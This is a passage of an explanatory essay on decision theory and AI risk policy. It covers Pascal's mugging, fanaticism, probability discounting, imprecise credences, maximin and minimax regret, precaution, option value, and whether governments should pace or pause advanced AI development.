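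*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns this into a dialogue with easier numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a larger payment tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the man will return ten times the money, but a much lower chance that he will return 2,000 times as much, since he doubts the man is that rich. The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can give Pascal any finite number of extra happy days. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion (10^16) that the man has these powers and would keep his promise.

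The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10^18), so Pascal's expected gain in days is

10^18 × 1/10^16 − 1 = 99

Pascal can't find a mistake in the mugger's argument and hands over his wallet. Being more sceptical would not have saved him, because if he had named a lower probability, the mugger could have raised the offer to compensate.

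### A chain of small trades

Most people think Pascal should have refused, but it is hard to find a rule that lets him refuse without creating problems in other cases. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that every such rule has worse consequences than accepting bets of this kind. In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that any chance of a large enough gain, however tiny, is better than a certain modest gain. In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one person from malaria, or on research into running human minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but success would create infinitely many happy lives. A fanatic would fund the research even if the chance of success were 1 in 10^100.

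One of Wilkinson's arguments starts with a donor who can either save one life for certain or take a 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion. Few people would refuse the gamble. Each later offer would save vastly more people than the last, with a chance of success 99.9999% as high. If every trade is an improvement, the donor should keep trading, even though after about 14 million trades the chance of saving anybody is below one in a million.

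Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, tell a similar story about a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 99.8%, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10^21, and the holder dies that night.

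Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value such tickets must have one of three unwelcome features. Under a reckless theory, the holder should keep trading to the end. Under a timid theory, the holder may refuse some trade because it slightly lowers the probability of winning, however much bigger the prize becomes. The third option is to reject the rule that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A. Someone who rejects this rule could prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, and pay for each exchange until they were back where they started.

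Recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism, leads back to Pascal's wager. If a tiny chance of a huge finite prize can outweigh any sure thing, so can a tiny chance of an infinite prize. The many-gods reply works only if the chances on each side balance exactly, which Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, calls "suspiciously convenient". Barrett concludes that fanatics would in practice have to keep searching for slight differences in the probability of infinite value and neglect everything else.

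Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle in which timidity is harder to accept than in Wilkinson's chain, where he admits that refusing one trade might seem a minor drawback if it avoids fanaticism. A ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and saves 1,000 people if it does. Someone offers to change the ticket so that 99% of wins save 10,000 people and the other 1% save only 999. The next change raises 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the ticket has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory can imply that the original ticket was just as good, although each change made a win almost certain to save ten times as many people, at the risk of losing one life.

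### Putting a ceiling on value

Pascal could refuse the mugger if there were a limit to how good his life could get. Suppose no number of extra days could be worth more to him than a billion times the value of one happy day. At a probability of one in 10^16, the mugger's best offer is then worth at most a ten-millionth of a happy day. Jones's model of income has a limit of this kind when *γ* is 2, which is why even infinite income justifies only a limited risk of extinction.

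A ceiling on value is believable for one person's income, and perhaps for one person's years of life, but much less so for the number of people saved. If good lives add less value as the total approaches a limit, how much it matters to save someone depends on how many good lives there have been elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas point out that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people could then be a trivial achievement, just because things had gone well in remote galaxies long ago. Wilkinson raises the same problem with ancient Egypt, since a donor choosing between two charities today might need to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

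The mugger could threaten suffering instead of offering happiness, so a full defence would also need a limit on how bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas find such a limit even harder to believe in, because another year of misery doesn't seem to matter less when there has already been a lot of it.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended this in 2019 and named it Nicolausian discounting. Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting* quotes Monton's rule that "small probabilities should be discounted down to zero before maximizing expected utility".

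One of Monton's reasons is that people live only once. A gambler who takes the same good bet thousands of times can expect the wins to cover the losses, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a bet like the mugger's. Wilkinson agrees that this matters when people choose for themselves. He thinks it matters less in ethics, because the state of the world depends on the choices of countless people, and among so many choices some long shots can succeed.

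It isn't clear how small a probability has to be before people can ignore it. The French naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000 in 1777, because a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying within a day and doesn't worry about it. But the answer depends on how people divide up the possibilities. A 10% risk over ten years is about one in 36,500 per day, so someone who applied Buffon's threshold to each day separately would never act on it. Beckstead and Thomas note that "ten years of happy life" can be described as a single outcome with a 50% chance or as countless slightly different outcomes, each too unlikely to count.

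They suggest repairing this by ordering the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, except to break ties. This removes the problem of dividing outcomes, but the theory is still timid. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of Nicolausian discounting, including this one, leads either to fanatical choices or to circular preferences.

Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows that people who ignore small probabilities can also lose money through a series of trades that each look good to them. Suppose a woman ignores any chance below one in a million. She has a lottery ticket that gives her a one-in-20 chance of reaching a second round, where she would have a one-in-100,000 chance of winning £1 billion. Her overall chance is one in two million, so she considers the ticket worthless. She pays a dealer 10p to swap it for a ticket that pays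 £10 if she reaches the second round.

If she reaches the second round, the original ticket's chance of winning is one in 100,000. That is above her threshold, so she values the ticket at £10,000 and pays the dealer £1 to swap back. She then has the ticket she began with and is £1.10 poorer. If she never reaches the second round, she has lost 10p. Either way, she would have done better to keep her ticket. She could avoid the loss by planning ahead and refusing the first swap, but then she would be acting on a chance she claims to ignore. Kosonen considers several ways of escaping such traps, but still concludes that the traps make discounting less plausible.

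### Probabilities that fall as the promises grow

Pascal at first sensibly thought that the mugger was less likely to keep a promise to return 2,000 times his money than a promise to return ten times. If the probability he assigned to repayment fell at least as fast as the offers rose, no offer could tempt him.

Scientists often give complicated theories a lower prior than simple ones, but that doesn't lower the credence fast enough to offset the growth in stakes. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, explains that the number of people in a story can grow far faster than the story's complexity. For example, adding one arrow to 3^^^^3 takes a single character and makes the number unimaginably larger.

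The economist Robin Hanson suggested a stronger penalty in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post. If one person has the fate of *N* others in their hands, only one of those *N* + 1 people is making the decision. Before looking at any other evidence, a person should therefore give themselves at most a 1/(*N* + 1) chance of being the one who decides. Let *q* be the credence that the rest of the mugger's story is true. The expected number of lives saved by paying him is then

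*N* × *q*/(*N* + 1)

which is always less than *q*. If *q* is one in a quadrillion, paying saves less than a quadrillionth of a life, whether the mugger threatens a thousand people or 3^^^^3.

Hanson's argument depends on the number of people affected, so it helps less with Bostrom's version, in which the mugger offers Pascal extra days of his own life. It can also make a person too resistant to evidence. Someone with a prior of one in 3^^^^3 would have to think the mugger was lying even if he stopped the sun in the sky to prove his powers. A prior of one in billions can be overcome by ordinary evidence, such as the evidence that a president with nuclear weapons can affect billions of people.

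MacAskill doubts that this is the most influential century in history for a similar reason. If 10^16 people will live on Earth, the eight billion alive now are about one in 1.25 million of them, so the prior probability that they live in the most influential century is very low. Evidence about AI could still be strong enough to overcome it.

### Why poorly supported estimates should shrink

The mugger's promise is an extreme case of a problem that also affects ordinary decisions. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described the "optimiser's curse": people who choose the option with the highest estimated value tend to be disappointed, even if none of the estimates is biased.

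Suppose ten projects would each save exactly 100 lives, but a donor has only estimates, with random errors whose standard deviation is 50. The highest estimate will be about 177 on average, so a donor who picks that project will expect it to save about 77 more lives than it does. Now suppose one of the ten is highly speculative, and the error in its estimate has a standard deviation of 500. Choosing the highest estimate then favours this project, the one the donor knows least about, because its estimate will be the highest about 44% of the time and will average roughly 550 when it is.

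The remedy is to combine each estimate with what the person would have expected without it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in a 2011 essay on why donors should not take expected value estimates literally. Suppose a person's prior for a project's value follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. An unbiased estimate *e* has normally distributed errors with standard deviation *t*. The adjusted estimate is

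(*m*/*s*² + *e*/*t*²) ÷ (1/*s*² + 1/*t*²)

This is a weighted average of *m* and *e*, in which the more precise number counts for more. For example, a donor might expect projects to save 100 lives on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Someone claims that a new project will save 10,000 lives, with a standard error of 5,000. The adjusted estimate is

(100/2,500 + 10,000/25,000,000) ÷ (1/2,500 + 1/25,000,000) ≈ 101

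The new estimate has raised the donor's expectation by one life. A more careful study with a more modest result can do much more:

| Claimed number of lives saved | Standard error | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 101 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 100.01 |

In the last two rows, the error grows in proportion to the claim, and the larger claim has less effect. On these assumptions, the mugger would weaken his case by making a larger claim.

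Much of this result comes from the bell curve, which makes extreme values practically impossible. A project that saves 1,000 lives would be 18 standard deviations above the average. Yet smallpox vaccination has saved many millions, and a donor with this prior would have dismissed any estimate that high. Suppose instead that a typical project saves 100 lives and that each standard deviation above this multiplies the number by ten. If the million-life estimate has a standard error of a factor of 100, the adjusted expected value is about 5,300 lives. This is lower than the estimate by a factor of almost 200, but the project is still worth a close look. With a prior that gives even more weight to extreme values, a mugger's promise could again be large enough to justify paying.

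*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue, with a friend advising Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own calculations of expected utility. People can apply the same advice to estimates of the risk from AI. Allowing for mistakes, like allowing for a flawed argument, can raise a very low estimate as well as lower a high one.

### Whether concern about AI is a Pascal's mugging

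In a Pascal's mugging, the probability is so small that it matters only because the promised payoff is so large. Most published estimates of the risk from AI are far larger than that. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a person's lifetime chance of dying in a car accident is about one in 100. People don't call it fanatical to wear a seatbelt or buy life insurance. Those who give AI a 1% to 10% chance of killing everyone therefore think that outcome is at least as likely as dying in a car accident.

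The lower estimates aren't Pascalian either. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is about one in 260. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports that a quarter of the AI experts in the same tournament gave 0.25% or less. Even at 0.25%, the expected number of deaths among people now alive is 20 million.

People often treat chances of this size as if they were zero. Wilkinson cites one study in which many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk, and another in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. The same habit may partly explain why some people feel that AI risk is too remote to matter.

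The estimates may still be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the numbers lack support, and someone who agrees should shrink them towards what they would otherwise believe. But even if they shrink 10% to 0.1%, a 0.1% chance of eight billion deaths is still eight million expected deaths, which justifies a good deal of precaution without counting anyone not yet born. The probability would have to be many more factors of ten smaller before the worry became a Pascal's mugging.

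In the tournament, about one participant in 20 put the risk at one in a million or less. A tiny probability can still be a good reason to act when solid evidence supports it. Governments pay astronomers to look for large asteroids, although an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs has only about a one-in-100-million chance in a given year. Astronomers base that number on craters and observed orbits. A person who gives AI a one-in-ten-million chance of killing everyone may mean only that they don't want to say zero. They could just as easily have said one in ten billion, which would reduce the expected deaths from 800 to fewer than one. It makes little sense to base a decision on a number that could so easily have been a thousand times smaller.

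The comparison with a mugging is also fairer when the argument depends on future generations. In Balfour (2021), *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub persuades Pascal's descendant to consider buying him a pint by appealing to the future of humanity, with no need for magic. If 10^16 people could live on Earth, and buying the pint had a one in 10^16 chance of preventing extinction, it would save one life on average. If we count only people now alive, it would save less than a millionth of a life. Gowers's argument for funding AI safety doesn't have this weakness, because it depends only on people now alive.

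Some arguments about future generations do not depend on tiny probabilities. According to a summary of Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, people who ignore very small chances may still have reason to give priority to the far future. If a law cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, a person could value it for the sake of future people and still refuse to give the stranger a pint. The size of the benefit would be uncertain because it depends on how long humanity would last afterwards.

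### One person's effort and one person's vote

Even if the total risk is 10%, one researcher or donor will probably change it very little. Voters are in a similar position. The statistician Andrew Gelman and two colleagues estimated that an average American voter had about a one-in-60-million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Suppose the better candidate would bring benefits worth $100 to each of 300 million people, or $30 billion in total. A one-in-60-million chance of producing that benefit is worth $500, which is a good return for an hour spent voting.

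Most people don't think voting is fanatical, perhaps because voters together are certain to decide the result. Each voter's small chance of making a difference is a share of the group's large effect. Work on AI can have the same structure. If 10,000 researchers together reduced the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, each would have reduced it by one in a million on average, which would save 8,000 expected lives among people now alive. If everyone ignored chances as small as their own, nobody would vote or do the research.

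The mugger's victims have no such collective power. Suppose all eight billion people on Earth handed their wallets to muggers like Pascal's, and each promise had an independent one-in-10^16 chance of being genuine. The chance that anyone would receive anything would still be less than one in a million. Wilkinson's point that long shots pay off when enough people take them is true in theory, but there are far too few people for it to help here.

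Comparing AI safety work to voting makes the case for it look stronger than it is, though. Officials count votes by a known rule, and an extra vote for a candidate can't normally make that candidate lose. Nobody knows whether 10,000 safety researchers would reduce the risk, or by how much. Their work could make AI systems more useful, which could attract investment and bring dangerous systems sooner. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they lower the risk by one percentage point, a 40% chance that they raise it by one, and a 10% chance that they make no difference. The expected reduction is then a tenth of a point, and the expected number of lives saved per researcher falls from 8,000 to 800.

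That is still a large number, but it depends on a small difference between two guesses. If the chances of helping and harming were 45% each, the number would be zero, and if the two guesses were reversed, the researchers would do harm on average. A researcher can improve on those guesses by choosing work that would be useful under several views of the danger, and by checking whether it has the intended effect. Pascal had no comparable way to test the mugger's promise before handing over his wallet.

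## Choosing when no probability can be trusted

The expected benefit of 10,000 safety researchers fell to zero when two guesses changed by five percentage points each. Someone who trusts neither guess, and can't improve either, still has to decide whether to fund the researchers. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, some of which need only a range of probabilities and some of which need none.

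### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty in 1921. He used "risk" for cases where people can measure the probability, such as drawing a spade from a full pack of cards, and "uncertainty" for cases where they can't. According to *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961), Knight thought numerical probabilities useless when people had no statistics on similar events, could not calculate the chance in advance, faced a unique event, or had to make an important decision once and for all. The decision to build a superintelligence fits all four descriptions.

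Other economists doubted that the distinction mattered. Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that people seemed to react to Knight's uncertainties much as they do to ordinary risks. Daniel Ellsberg found a choice in which they react differently.

Two urns each hold 100 balls, all red or black. One holds exactly 50 of each colour, and the other holds an unknown mixture. A player wins $100 by drawing the colour they bet on. When Ellsberg asked people which urn they would rather use for a bet on red, most chose the one with the known mixture, and they chose it again for a bet on black. No probabilities can explain both choices. The first implies that red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, and the second implies the same for black, yet the two chances must add up to 100%.

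Ellsberg considered these choices deliberate and reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports that many later experiments found the same pattern, though some found it less common than people assume. It also mentions another explanation, that people suspect a trick when offered a bet on unknown odds.

Ellsberg's unknown urn is a mild case, because everyone knows how many balls it holds and how a draw works. Analysts use the term "deep uncertainty" when people do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities or the model. With AI, people disagree even about which events could lead to a catastrophe.

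### Credences that cover a range

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger in the street who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. Any exact figure, such as 54%, would be hard to defend as the chance that the next object is toothpaste. Many philosophers think a bystander should instead have an imprecise credence, a range of probabilities such as 10% to 80%.

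The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a person with such a credence to a committee. Each member holds one exact probability that the evidence allows, and updates it separately by Bayes' rule when new evidence arrives. If the members' estimates of the risk from AI range from 1% to 10%, evidence that is five times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't would move the range to about 5% to 36%. Every member would then think the risk is higher, but their estimates would be further apart in percentage points.

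If a committee's members start with every probability from 0 to 1, no evidence can narrow that range. The members at 0 and 1 cannot move, and the others still fill the range between however far they move. Someone who says that the risk from AI could be anything at all probably doesn't mean this, because then no future evidence could change their view.

### Two bets that guarantee a profit

Elga thinks that a perfectly rational person always has exact credences. His argument uses two bets, offered one after the other. For example, bet A might lose $10 if it rains tomorrow and win $15 if it stays dry, while bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5.

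A person with an exact credence in rain will accept A if their credence is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so they always accept at least one. For a person whose credence runs from 10% to 80%, the expected value of A runs from −$5 to $12.50, and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. Because either bet could have a positive or negative expected value, many proposed rules allow this person to refuse A and then refuse B, even though accepting both would guarantee $5.

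A government could make the same mistake with AI. It might refuse to fund an ambitious medical project because AI may be dangerous, then refuse to fund safety research because AI may be harmless. Funding both would have been better than funding neither, whether or not AI was dangerous.

One remedy is to bet as if the credence were the midpoint of the range. For the bag, that means paying up to $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if the next object is toothpaste. Elga objects that if the evidence is too vague to justify an exact probability, it is too vague to justify an exact price. The same objection applies to Geoffrey Irving's 50%, the middle of his old range of 10% to 90%, if he uses it to make decisions.

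A better reply is to choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest, while anticipating later choices. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, applies this to the two bets. A person who has accepted A will also accept B, because both together bring a certain $5, while the expected value of A alone could be as low as −$5. A person who has refused A will also refuse B, because the expected value of B alone could be as low as −$7.50. Anyone who foresees this when offered A is choosing between $5 and nothing, so they accept both bets.

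Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that his argument does not refute this rule. He adds that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, which would be a serious fault when judging AI risk, where evidence is scarce. Mahtani also rejects the reply, because she thinks a person with an imprecise credence would bet unpredictably and so could not foresee how they would respond to the second bet.

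Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much about what rational choice requires, and that a person with an imprecise credence may sometimes refuse both bets without being irrational. That is hard to accept when taking both bets guarantees $5. But real decisions rarely offer a guaranteed gain, and a government can avoid most of the problem by considering related decisions together instead of one at a time.

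### One choice under several rules

Suppose a country's leaders must choose between racing ahead with AI and going slowly. The numbers below are invented units of value:

| | If AI is benign | If AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Race ahead | 100 | −1,000 |
| Go slowly | 60 | −100 |

If *p* is the probability that AI is dangerous, the expected value of racing is 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, or 100 − 1,100*p*. The expected value of going slowly is 60(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 60 − 160*p*. The two are equal when 940*p* = 40, so going slowly is better once *p* is above about 4.3%.

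Leaders whose credence runs from 1% to 10% can't decide this way, because racing is better at 1% (89 against 58.4) and going slowly is better at 10% (44 against −10). This is different from thinking the two options equally good. If they were equal, adding one unit to both outcomes of going slowly would make going slowly the better choice, but here it would leave the choice just as open.

The leaders could ignore probability altogether. Under the maximin rule, they would compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the least bad. Here that means going slowly, since −100 is better than −1,000. Under the minimax regret rule, they would work out how far each outcome falls short of the best one available in the same circumstances, then choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. If AI is benign, going slowly falls 40 short of racing. If it is dangerous, racing falls 900 short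 of going slowly. They would therefore go slowly under this rule too.

| Rule | Racing | Going slowly | Recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at 1% | 89 | 58.4 | Racing |
| Expected value at the midpoint, 5.5% | 39.5 | 51.2 | Going slowly |
| Expected value at 10% | −10 | 44 | Going slowly |
| Highest of the lowest expected values, 1% to 10% | −10 | 44 | Going slowly |
| Highest of the highest expected values, 1% to 10% | 89 | 58.4 | Racing |
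| Maximin | −1,000 | −100 | Going slowly |
| Minimax regret | 900 | 40 | Going slowly |

Most of the rules recommend going slowly, but their agreement is weak evidence because several have known faults. Maximin, for example, would give the same answer if the chance of danger were one in a trillion, so a person who always followed it would never cross a road to buy bread.

Minimax regret, which seems more moderate, always picks the same option as an expected value calculation that gives each circumstance a 50% chance when there are two options and two possible circumstances. Leaders who use it because they distrust probabilities are therefore acting as if AI had a 50% chance of being dangerous, which is far above most of the survey estimates.

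Strangely, the rule can also change its answer when the leaders are offered an option they will not take. Suppose an adviser mentions a third option, racing with no safety testing at all, worth 2,000 if AI is benign and −5,000 if it is dangerous. Its maximum regret is 4,900, so the rule rejects it. But the best outcome in the benign case is now 2,000, which raises the maximum regret to 1,900 for racing and 1,940 for going slowly, so the rule now recommends racing instead of going slowly.

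### Which results depend on the invented numbers

The 4.3% threshold depends only on the payoffs. Going slowly yields 40 less than racing if AI is benign and 900 more if it is dangerous, so the threshold is 40 ÷ (40 + 900). If racing to a benign AI were worth 2,000, because it would end ageing decades sooner, going slowly would yield 1,940 less and the threshold would rise to 68%. The minimax-regret choice would also change to racing.

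Maximin would still favour going slowly, because it ignores good outcomes and compares only the worst case of each option. But if a careless rival would build the dangerous AI anyway, both options could end at −1,000. Going slowly would then give up 40 units in the benign case without improving the worst case.

### Precaution and its opposite

The precautionary principle is an attempt to put concern about worst cases into law. Its weak form is that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. Governments accepted a version of this in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures to prevent environmental harm. Few people object to that, partly because it doesn't specify which measures to take.

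The strong form of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this would forbid everything, including precautions. Closing nuclear power stations removes the risk of a meltdown, but people may then burn more coal, which produces deadly smoke. Slow approval of new medicines protects some patients from side effects, but others die waiting for treatment.

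Sunstein proposed a narrower principle for catastrophes. It applies when people can't assign probabilities to the outcomes and one policy's worst outcome is much worse than another's. Governments should then avoid the worst outcome unless they would have to give up an extreme amount to do so. In the toy choice, going slowly avoids −1,000 and gives up at most 40, so the principle favours it. If going slowly meant giving up as much as 1,940, maximin would still favour it, but Sunstein's principle might not.

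A ban on advanced AI could also end in catastrophe. It could leave people without the tools to stop an engineered pandemic, or let a less careful government take the lead in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to raise existential risk. If extinction could follow whether or not advanced AI is banned, comparing worst cases isn't enough to choose a policy. Somebody has to judge which policy is more likely to lead to extinction.

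That judgement may not need exact numbers. Humanity has survived every decade so far without a superintelligence, including eight with nuclear weapons, which is some evidence that it could survive another. Nobody has lived with a superintelligence. This supports a ten-year delay better than a permanent ban, because a ban would give dangers other than AI much longer to cause harm.

### Keeping the option to change course

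A government that floods a valley to build a dam can't restore the valley later. If it waits, it can still build the dam next year, and may have learned by then how much people value the valley. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that waiting therefore has an extra value, now called option value, even for a government that doesn't mind taking risks.

The toy choice leaves this out, because it assumes that leaders who go slowly must do so for ever. Suppose instead that going slowly lets them find out in time whether AI is dangerous. If it is benign, they speed up and end with 90, having lost 10 by the delay. If it is dangerous, they carry on slowly and end with −100. At a 4% risk, racing is worth 56, and going slowly without learning anything is worth 53.6. Going slowly with the chance to learn is worth

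0.96 × 90 − 0.04 × 100 = 82.4

The risk at which going slowly becomes the better choice falls from 4.3% to about 1.1%. If the leaders have only a one-in-four chance of learning the answer in time, this threshold falls only to 3.5%. The case for delay depends heavily on whether anyone uses the time to look for the answer.

Delay can also do permanent harm, since patients may die waiting for a cure and a temporary law may be hard to repeal. But extinction is the most irreversible of these outcomes because it also ends every later chance to correct a mistake.

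### Effects nobody can foresee

A driver who stops while someone helps an old man across the road gets home slightly later, and he and his wife may conceive a different child as a result. That child's descendants could include a tyrant or a great doctor. The philosopher Hilary Greaves argued in *Cluelessness* (2016) that people can usually ignore such effects, because they have no more reason to expect a tyrant if they help than if they don't.

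She found other cases harder to dismiss. Sometimes people have definite reasons to expect both large long-run benefits and large long-run harms from an action, with no good way to weigh them. A pause in AI development is a clear example. It would give safety researchers more time, but chip makers might keep improving their products, which would make progress more sudden when work resumed, and some of the work might move to secret military laboratories. An honest estimate of the probability that a pause would help humanity over the next thousand years could be a range too wide to settle the choice.

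This applies to almost everything people do, including racing ahead, so it doesn't justify carrying on as before. It does count against any policy justified only by a long chain of predicted effects. It is less of a problem for arguments that count only people now alive, because most of the relevant effects would come within a lifetime. Those arguments still depend on a judgement about whether a pause would make the next few decades safer.

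### Testing a policy against many futures

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the research organisation RAND developed a different approach, robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with a policy and look for futures in which it would fail, whereas they would usually predict the future and then choose the best policy for it. A computer runs the policy through hundreds or thousands of scenarios that combine different assumptions. The analysts identify what the failures have in common, revise the policy to address them, and run the scenarios again. They want a policy that does reasonably well in most plausible futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

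Going slowly in the toy choice can go through the same test. Suppose a rival may race whatever the leaders do, and that if AI is dangerous, the rival's AI causes the full loss of 1,000. The risk of danger at which going slowly becomes better then depends on how likely the rival is to race:

| Chance that the rival races anyway | Going slowly is better if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3% |
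| 25% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 8.2% |
| 75% | 15% |
| 90% | 31% |

If the rival has more than a 60% chance of racing, going slowly is worse whether leaders put the probability of danger at 1%, 10% or anywhere in between. They can therefore disagree about the risk from AI and still see that their next step should be an agreement with the rival and a way to check that it complies. They could then run the scenarios again to look for ways the agreement might fail.

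The method can't reveal a danger that nobody has put into the model. It also doesn't produce probabilities. A policy that succeeds in 900 of 1,000 scenarios doesn't have a 90% chance of success, because analysts chose the scenarios and the real world may resemble the 100 in which the policy fails.

### Measures that help whatever the risk

Governments must either act on AI with weak evidence, and risk making rules that turn out to be useless or harmful, or wait for proof of a danger that may come too late to prevent the damage. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which an international group of experts wrote for governments, calls this the "evidence dilemma".

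*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and RAND staff revised, describes what could go wrong if governments prepare for very capable AI and if they don't. If it arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies could release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, early preparation will still have produced useful testing laboratories and trained staff. But badly designed rules could favour large companies over small ones, hold back the use of AI to defend against attacks, and discourage research. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never tried to make. The report also warns that pointing to a possible catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending.

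It recommends starting with measures that are worth having in every scenario, such as government experts who understand the technology, the ability to test advanced systems, and regular meetings between countries. Narayanan and Kapoor propose something similar in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They call for policies that are compatible with many estimates of the risk and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible.

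This test is attractive for choosing where to start, but too strict for everything a government does. Fire insurance fails it, because a household that never has a fire would have been better off without the policy. In the toy choice, going slowly always fails it, because it loses 40 whenever AI is benign. A government that used only this test would race even if it thought the risk was 50%. A reader made a similar point in a comment on the essay, asking whether policies shouldn't also be helpful on balance if the risk is high.

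Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a household knows roughly how often houses burn down, while nobody has comparable figures for AI. But there are also no figures showing that a race to superintelligence is safe, so their test, like their view of the burden of evidence, determines in advance who bears the consequences of not knowing.

### Pacing and pausing

Supporters of a slowdown think testing and expertise may not be enough, because if leading systems become dangerous within a few years, measuring the danger helps only if somebody can then stop the work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concedes that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of the preparations it recommends may not be ready in time. It gives this as a reason for governments to begin at once with whatever they can do quickly.

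Pacing and pausing are two options between full speed and a complete stop. Pacing means slowing the most advanced work enough for safety research, testing and law to keep up, while development and ordinary use continue. Pausing means stopping the most advanced work for a time. Pacing loses fewer of the benefits than a pause, but gives less protection if the next generation of systems is the dangerous one. Both work badly if only one company or country takes part.

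Preparing in advance to slow AI research, as Chan and colleagues propose, would keep that option open. If AI proved harmless, inspectors, reporting rules and an agreed procedure for halting a training run would have been a burden, but a much smaller one than a slowdown. People who put the risk at 0.4% and people who put it at 25% could both support these measures, though they would still disagree about when to use them. Someone who thinks governments would misuse such powers might not support them.

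They could partly settle that in advance by naming the evidence that would change the policy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that governments should rethink any plan that assumes slow progress if AI can finish software projects of several weeks on its own, or takes over more than half of AI research. The second may not be far off, given Anthropic's estimate of 26% for Claude in August 2026, although that measure is not quite the same.

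The report advises against making the response automatic. AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy barely changed. An automatic rule could force a costly pause because of a misleading test result. But if a government promises only to reconsider, it can do so and still do nothing, especially under pressure from companies and foreign rivals. A compromise is to make a short pause automatic and require a new decision to extend it. A false alarm would then lead to a pause of a few months, and a government that wanted to ignore a real alarm would have to say so publicly.

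Different policies can also require different evidence. The same report argues that security measures should respond to what a system can do in tests before its release, because a model that can help design a deadly virus is already dangerous while it is on a company's computers. Help for people who lose their jobs can wait until economists see jobs disappearing, if governments have already built the means to deliver it. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts for decisions like the second, where the stakes are lower and people can check the forecasters' records.
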